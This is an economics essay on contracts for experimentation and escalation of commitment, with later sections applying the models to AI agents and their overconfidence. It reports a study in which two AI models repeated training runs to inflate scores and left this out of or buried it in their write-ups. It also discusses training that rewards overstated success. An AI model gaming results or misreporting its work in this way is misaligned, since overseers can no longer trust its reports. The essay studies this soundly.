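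The experiment tested a separate theory of contests by Halac, Kartik and Liu, which predicts when an organiser should publish early results. According to the theory, when λ is 0.25 the organiser should publish them and give the whole prize to the first winner. In the laboratory, keeping results private and splitting the prize among everyone who succeeded led to at least as many second attempts. The experiment had no employer who set bonuses without knowing the subjects' beliefs, so it shows how people respond to failure but not whether they would exploit a difference between their beliefs and an employer's.

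### Admitting that a project is weak

In Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues' first experiment, 277 participants at Florida State University played a game about honest reporting. In each group, two or three agents each had a project that was either strong, worth $10, or weak, worth less, and only the agent knew which. Each agent told a decision-maker that his project was strong or weak, and she either accepted one project or started a new round with new projects. She and the winning agent each received the accepted project's value, and the other agents received nothing.

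An agent with a weak project may gain by admitting it, because he could have a strong one in the next round. The table compares his expected payoffs from honesty and lying, assuming everyone else is honest. We calculated the last column from the paper's regression estimates.

| Chance that a project is weak | Value of a weak project | Agents | Expected gain from honesty | Expected gain from a lie | Agents with weak projects who were honest |
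|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.00 | 2 | $4.50 | $1.90 | 85% |
| 75% | $2.00 | 2 | $3.75 | $1.75 | 51% |
| 60% | $2.00 | 2 | $3.00 | $1.60 | 65% |
| 90% | $3.50 | 2 | $4.50 | $3.33 | 74% |
| 90% | $5.00 | 2 | $4.50 | $4.75 | 51% |
| 90% | $2.00 | 3 | $2.70 | $1.81 | 72% |

Agents were less honest when a weak project was worth more, when strong projects were more common and when they had more competitors. This broadly fits the theory, but the theory predicts that everyone will be honest in every row except the fifth. Nearly half the agents lied in the second row, although honesty was worth more than twice as much as lying, and half told the truth in the fifth row, although lying paid slightly better.

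Some people may dislike lying even when they would benefit from it. Others may expect their competitors to lie, which makes honesty less rewarding because a liar may win before the next round. In a second experiment, subjects played the game ten times with new partners and became less honest over time, often as they came to expect less honesty from others.

Here, the prospect of a better project compensates the agent for giving up the one he has, as the payment for bad news does in Madsen's model. But the experimenters told each agent how good his project was, so agents didn't have to work to find out and couldn't stay hopeful by idling.

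Two other experiments looked more directly at how private information affects decisions to continue. Harrison and Harrell (1993), in *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers Project Evaluation Decisions*, studied agents who had private information and an incentive to shirk. Their results supported the idea that continuing a failing project can be rational for such an agent even when it looks irrational to the principal. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009), in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena*, also found that unequal information is important in determining when people persist with a failing course of action. Psychologists call this persistence escalation of commitment. Berg and colleagues conclude that an organisation may be able to reduce it by changing who knows what or how people are rewarded.

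Both results support the claim that agents use what they know to prolong projects. They are weaker evidence for the kind of private learning that Bergemann and Hege model, in which the agent gains his advantage by secretly not working. Workplace surveys are even less informative. In the survey of software practitioners that Green and Taylor cite, a person who has seen one false report in a long career counts the same as one who sees them every week.

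### Drug firms with only one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, looked for late stopping in the records of 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002, all sponsored by publicly traded firms. Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials look for signs that it works, and Phase III trials test it on larger groups.

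Guedj and Scharfstein found that firms that had not yet developed a drug successfully were more likely than established ones to move a candidate from Phase I to Phase II. Their candidates had much less promising results in Phase II and were less likely to reach Phase III or win approval. The pattern was stronger among young firms with large cash reserves. They conclude that managers are reluctant to abandon a firm's only viable drug, but more willing to drop a weak one when they have several in development.

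This fits the laboratory evidence on honesty, because a manager with no other drug has no better project to look forward to. It is also compatible with Bergemann and Hege's prediction that funding ends too early, because the investor in their model decides each period whether to pay for another round. Shareholders of a cash-rich firm have already handed over the money, so the managers can continue without asking them.

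The records do not show that the managers knew their drugs were weak. People who build a firm around a single drug are likely to be those who believe in it most, and an honest optimist would make the same decisions as a manager protecting his job. Differences in firms' cash reserves don't show this either, because a firm that is short of money may have to drop candidates worth testing. A richer firm could therefore advance more weak candidates and still be closer to the efficient rule.

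A small firm's candidates may fail more often even if the firm abandons them at the efficient point. If a trial costs the firm less, perhaps because its staff have no other drug to work on, it is efficient for the firm to continue with candidates that are less likely to succeed, and a larger share of its candidates will fail. To show that the firm continues too long, we would need to know whether the least promising candidate it advances is worth the cost of the next trial, which the average success rate does not measure.

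Firms may also start with different kinds of candidates. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009) compares established drug companies with biotech firms using more than 3,000 projects in preclinical and clinical trials between 1980 and 1994. It stresses that firms decide whether to advance a compound based on its expected market as well as its scientific promise. A firm might therefore reasonably prefer a doubtful drug with a large market to a more promising one with a small market.

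If developers know more about their compounds than buyers do, they should be keener to license out the weak ones, which is a form of adverse selection. *A breath of fresh air* describes mixed evidence on this. Danzon and colleagues found that licensing raised a compound's chance of success, while two other studies found that licensed compounds did worse than those a firm had developed itself. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because an experienced buyer may run better trials that make up for a weaker compound.

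Public news could help to separate these explanations. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger 2021) studies how drug firms learn from competitors' failures. When a similar drug fails publicly, a manager can't hide the news from his investors, and they should all become less hopeful. If he could keep his project going only by hiding bad results, the news should lead the firm to stop. If he and the investors continue, the investors may share his optimism or have another reason to persist. We still can't infer from their reaction what the manager had privately learned beforehand.

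### Money already spent and other reasons to persist

Money a firm has already spent should not affect whether it continues. In the running example, a fourth attempt is not worth its cost, whether the first three cost 0.3 or 3 in total. People who continue because of past spending commit the sunk-cost fallacy.

Guenzel and Liu (2023), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, find signs of this in clinical trials. Firms were more likely to move to the next phase after an unexpected delay or an unexpected rise in cost caused by exchange rates. The exchange-rate result is harder to explain by private learning, because a change in a currency's value gives the firm no information about whether a drug works. If the change also made the next trial more expensive, the firm should have been less willing to continue.

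A delay is more ambiguous. Some trials run until a certain number of patients have relapsed or died, so a long trial may mean that patients are doing well, which would give the firm good reason to continue. Even the result on exchange rates could involve a concern for reputation, if a manager who has overspent wants a success to justify the spending.

Budgets may help people stop a project even without penalties. In *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal on Software Project Escalation*, Lee, Keil and Kasi found in an experiment with 349 information technology professionals that setting very specific or very difficult budget and schedule goals could make escalation less likely. In the contracting models, a deadline matters because payments or funding end when it arrives. A goal can apparently influence people just by giving them a point at which to reconsider, so evidence that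 deadlines work does not by itself support the incentives in the models.

Onlookers may also reward an agent for persisting. Across three experiments with 3,888 participants, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found that observers saw people who stuck to a failing course as more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. Those people did later return 15 per cent more money than people who had changed course. But people were equally likely to persist in private, which suggests that impressing others was not their main motive. A manager who admits failure may still lose some trust, and a firm that wants to hear bad news may have to compensate him for this as well as for his lost budget.

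Career concerns can affect a project before anyone thinks of stopping it. Katok and Siemsen (2011), in *Why Genius Leads to Adversity*, propose that researchers choose unnecessarily difficult designs to prove their talent, which makes failure more likely. In the running example, such a researcher secretly lowers λ. Each failure is then weaker evidence against the project than his employer thinks, so he becomes more hopeful than she is even though he has worked hard throughout.

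A project that looks unprofitable may also be worth continuing. The dissertation *Economic studies in project escalation and project selection* models the value of working for one more period and then deciding whether to stop. This value can justify a period of work that would lose money by itself, as it does for the single player in Keller and colleagues' game. An outsider who looks only at the next period's costs and returns could therefore mistake an efficient decision for escalation.

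### What a direct test would need

Evidence on how firms arrange payments is also hard to interpret. Li cites Robinson and Stuart's finding that staged payment is widespread in alliances between biotech firms and their partners. He also notes that a US programme for small businesses normally funds development only after a project has passed a feasibility phase. But a funder has good reason to pay in stages even if the agent has no private information, because both parties may learn something that makes them want to stop.

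Payments that grow from one stage to the next do not confirm the prediction of rising bonuses either. In the models, the bonus for the same success is larger if it comes later. Suppose a drug company pays its partner $5 million when a compound passes Phase II and $50 million when it wins approval. Approval is worth more to the company than a good Phase II result, so the larger payment would fit almost any theory. To test the prediction, a researcher would need contracts that promise different amounts for the same result at different dates.

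Halac and colleagues cite a field experiment in Mali by Beaman and co-authors, which found that farmers differ in ways outsiders cannot observe. This supports one of the assumptions behind the contract, but not the contract itself. Halac and colleagues also predict that success rates will be lower and more varied where effort or ability is harder to observe. Comparing regions or crops could test this, but projects that are hard to observe may also be harder to complete.

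A laboratory test could use a bag of chips like Deck and Kimbrough's. The bag would be good with probability 0.6, and a quarter of the chips in a good bag would be green. In each of three periods, the subject would either draw a chip in private or skip the draw and keep $6, and the payer would see only green chips. At this scale, the myopic bonuses from the running example would be $40, $45 and $52, and a subject who understood the odds would skip two draws and make one in period 3. If the bonus were $52 throughout, the same subject would draw at least twice. Asking subjects how likely the bag is to be good would show whether those who skip a draw stay more hopeful than the payer expects.

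The gain from waiting in this game is only about $1.90. Deck and Kimbrough's subjects gave up more than that, at least $2.25 on average, whenever they drew again with little chance of winning. If people like to keep trying, the myopic bonuses might work well enough in practice, and the principal could save most of the learning rent. An experiment with larger stakes and repeated play could test whether subjects learn to wait.

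## Do the models describe AI agents that are given a task?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, without a person directing each step. A user who asks one to repair a large program or answer a research question may hear nothing for hours or days. Meanwhile, the agent has seen every failed test, which puts it in much the same position as the drug scientist.

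When an AI system is given a task, the agent in the contracting models could be either the system or the company that runs it and charges for its work. The models fit the company much better, because it bears the cost of the work and cares about being paid.

### Who bears the cost of the work?

An AI system saves no money by shirking, because the provider or the user pays for the tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Training may make a system tend to stop early or take shortcuts, which can look like shirking. But that does not show that the system loses something by working that a large enough bonus would make up for.

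A provider saves money by doing less, and its customers often can't see what it did. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a service that answers a client's questions using publicly available language models. The service secretly chooses how many tokens to use and whether to use a cheap model or a more capable, more expensive one. The client sees only how accurate the answers are and pays the service a fixed share of their value. Using more tokens makes the answers more accurate, but with diminishing returns.

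If the share is low, the service uses the cheap model. Above a certain share, the extra accuracy is worth its cost to the service, so the service switches to the better model. For two Llama models answering mathematics problems, the service is predicted to switch at a share of 37 per cent. We calculate from the fitted curves that accuracy then jumps from about 47 to 70 per cent. The client does best to offer just enough to cause the switch. She then keeps the value of about 45 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 37 under the best contract that leaves the service with the cheap model.

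Sreenivas and Larson then had a simple learning algorithm play the service, choosing a model and a token budget by trial and error over 2,000 rounds. For the two Llama models, it learned to switch at 41 per cent, compared with a predicted 37. In other pairings on the same problems, it typically switched within 10 to 15 per cent of the predicted point, and results were similar on exam questions from many subjects. A second algorithm, playing the client, found a share close to the best one. When a stronger language model was prompted to make the service's choices, it generally chose the right model but not the right token budget.

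Sreenivas and Larson set the token prices themselves, mostly at levels that would produce a switch. The experiments therefore show that simple algorithms can find the model's solution, but not that real providers behave this way. The model also does not involve private learning, since the tasks are all similar and the service learns nothing from a failure about whether the next attempt is worth making.

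In *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026) consider a customer who can leave at any time. Suppose she pays for each success but leaves after the first, as she might if she wanted one theorem proved. The provider then gets one payment whichever model it uses. In the benchmark data they use, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 per cent, but Opus costs 3.4 times as much per attempt. Sonnet needs two attempts on average and Opus 1.6, so a completed task costs the provider just over a third as much with Sonnet.

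Paying only for an unbroken run of successes also fails if the customer leaves at the first failure, because the provider then never earns anything. Velasevic and colleagues instead tie the payment to how likely the whole record of results would be under each model. This gives the provider a reason to use the better model no matter how the customer decides when to leave.

*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) adds the cost of inspecting the work, which the client must weigh against the rent she saves when tests are more informative. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) uses "contract" in another sense. The contract sets out a coding agent's task, its permissions, the evidence it must return and the terms on which a reviewer accepts the work, but not pay.

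No one appears to have applied a contract for experimentation to AI agents. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) uses similar mathematics, but it is about statistical testing rather than AI systems. It designs payments for agents who run repeated experiments and adapt them to the results, so that agents with no real effect to show have no reason to take part.

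A contract for experimentation could be useful to a customer who hires a provider to solve a problem that may be impossible. In the running example, her belief that the problem can be solved falls from 0.600 to 0.529 after one failed period. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model with a 0.10 chance of success per period instead of 0.25, its own belief would fall only to 0.574. It would save money and be more optimistic than the customer, so she would have to offer a learning rent to prevent this. We infer this from combining the two kinds of model.

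### Does a promise of pay change what a model does?

A user can't pay a language model but can promise it pay in the prompt. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested whether this makes any difference by telling a model in some prompts that its bonus and continued employment depended on showing success. In otherwise identical set-ups, the model solved 54 of 60 tasks without this message and 52 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

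This is weak evidence that models ignore such promises. The tasks were short, and the model solved most of them anyway, so a bonus could not have helped much. The experiment also didn't test a credible contract. But the result does show why we can't assume that a model will respond to incentives. The bonus schedules of Halac and colleagues work only if the agent compares today's bonus with tomorrow's and acts on the difference.

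Training is a closer equivalent to pay, because developers score a model's attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. But training happens before the user assigns her task, so it is more like shaping an employee's habits than offering him a bonus. The user has no later payment to promise or withhold.

Training could therefore produce false optimism even without any intent to deceive. If graders reward attempts that look successful and cannot tell which ones succeeded, training will favour reports that overstate success. A grader who knows the outcome can reward accuracy instead, as the drug company did when it paid for correct reports of side-effects.

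Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tried such a reward on a small language model with 7 billion parameters. At each step of a task, the model stated its confidence c that the whole attempt would succeed. The reward included the term

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. (Here c is not the cost of work.) If the true chance of success is 0.3, saying 0.3 earns 0.79 on average, while saying 0.9 earns 0.43. The model therefore scores best by stating the true probability.

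Hathidara used recorded attempts at an online shopping task to measure how often the model gave a higher confidence at a step from a successful attempt than at one from a failed attempt. The untrained model scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and training without a reward for accurate confidence raised this to only 56 per cent. Training with various rewards for accurate confidence raised it to between 82 and 88 per cent. In a separate experiment, the model learned from its own attempts at household tasks in a text game. Its confidence became more accurate, and it did not get worse at the tasks.

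This method needs an outcome for every attempt. A game provides one, but an open research question may not, so it's unclear how far the method would apply to research.

### Do AI agents learn from their failures?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 difficult software tasks to look for the kind of learning that the contracting models assume. A second agent, built on the same language model as the working agent, estimated the chance of success at several points.

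| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell by about as much in runs that later succeeded as in runs that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more in the successes. An observer learning from the evidence would have become more hopeful about the successful runs, so the decline is not good evidence of learning. Gemini was a partial exception, because its estimates separated successes from failures somewhat better by the halfway point than they had earlier.

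These models have since been superseded. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models solve more tasks but still judge poorly which ones they have solved. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that models were also overconfident before starting work. On two sets of command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38 and 41 points.

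Hathidara's trained model could often predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. It resembles an agent who knows his own ability before he signs a contract more than one who learns as he works.

A user could infer some of what the trained model learned without asking it. In two of Hathidara's three environments, a formula that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted success at least as well as the model's stated confidence. The stated confidence still contained some information after Hathidara removed the effect of steps and length, and only that information would give the user a reason to ask the model.

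An AI agent can also give up on ideas too easily. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on running the language model. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. The agents started with reasonable ideas but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and concluded that no method of that kind could work.

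In the terms of the contracting models, these agents treated weak tests as strong ones. Suppose a quick test of a good idea succeeds only one time in twenty. A failure should then lower the agent's belief that the idea is good only from 0.60 to 0.59. An agent that abandons the idea after such a test has drawn the wrong conclusion, and a bonus for honesty would not help, because its report of failure is sincere.

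### Do they hide failures or fail to notice them?

Poor self-knowledge seems to explain most of Kaddour and colleagues' results. The agent giving the estimates had not done the work and had no bonus to earn by praising it. A preference for its own model's work can't explain the overconfidence either, because GPT and Gemini were both overconfident, although GPT rated its own solutions more highly than other models' and Gemini rated GPT's more highly than its own.

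The agents may have been able to gain some of the knowledge they lacked. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating whether a solution would succeed, Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for failed solutions than for successful ones, although the differences could be due to chance. GPT lowered its estimates equally for both, so the new prompt did not make it better at telling them apart.

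*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case that is harder to explain by ignorance. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a better way of training language models. It compared their results with a recent method that neither model had seen. GPT achieved 15 per cent of that method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable achieved no improvement.

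Both models then repeated almost identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. The transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT did not mention them. Both also played down how much their methods owed to earlier work. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The transcripts don't show that the models were following a plan to mislead.

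Kirgis and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their agents began with attractive claims but withdrew them when the evidence didn't support them, and the researchers found no significant attempt to disguise a bad result. In their own reviews, the agents never recommended accepting the papers, but they were still too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" where the human experts gave a "reject" and a "strong reject".

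GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in both studies. It overstated its results for Epoch AI but reported a negative finding in a repeat of one of Kirgis and colleagues' experiments. This may be because Epoch AI asked for a method that beat a baseline, which left it little to submit if its search failed, whereas a research paper can report that nothing worked. With so few runs this is only a guess, but it would fit the contracting models, in which an agent's honesty depends on what he gets for admitting failure.

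A better test would use tasks the experimenter knows are impossible and vary whether admitting failure counts as a good answer. If the agent's private estimates stayed the same while its reports changed, that would point to strategic reporting. If its estimates and reports both stayed confident, the problem would be its judgement. Repeating the test after training a model on rewards for apparent success would show whether such training affects its judgement, its reports or both.

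### How much of the work is hidden?

Unlike the principal in the contracting models, a developer who runs an AI system can usually read a transcript of its steps, including failed tests and discarded ideas. In Epoch AI's study, one write-up omitted the repeated runs, but the researchers could find them in the record. A scientist could not pass off an idle month as a month of failed experiments if his laboratory kept such a record and the firm could understand it.

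But reading the record takes time. Owen and Bye note that misleading write-ups force a person to check all of the AI's research, which makes delegating it less useful. If nobody has time to read a long record, the work stays partly hidden. A customer who buys only the finished output may have no record to read, so her position is closer to the principal's in the models.

### Can the user keep to a budget?

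A user can easily set a stopping point for an AI agent by giving it a limit in tokens, dollars or hours that the software won't let it exceed. But she can always raise the limit later. Kirgis and colleagues gave their two main agents an extra 24 hours after both had submitted drafts that fell short of the standard.

In the contract models, an agent that expects an extension is tempted to put off work. That expectation may not affect an AI agent, particularly one with no memory of earlier tasks and no stake in continuing. Kirgis and colleagues' two main agents left more than half of their money for running the AI model unspent, although they had instructions to use the money and could check the balance. One declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the same questions, spent its full $3,000 in just over two of the six days. None of these agents seemed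 to be prolonging a project to enjoy its budget. The researchers think the agents lack a realistic sense of how much they can do in the time available.

A user who runs an AI system herself can still apply the efficient stopping rule, because it doesn't depend on incentives. She can also restart the same system with no memory of its failures, which a firm can't do with a scientist.

Repeated runs of the same model are less informative than they seem, because they share its weaknesses. Suppose she starts with a belief of 0.6 that a task is possible, and each run has a 25 per cent chance of success if it is. If the runs are independent, ten failures lower her belief to 0.08. Now suppose that if the task is possible, there is an even chance that this model can do it, and that if it can, each run succeeds half the time. The first run still has a 25 per cent chance of success on a possible task,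 but ten failures now lower her belief only to 0.43. This model almost certainly can't do the task, but the task may still be possible, so another model or a person may be worth trying.
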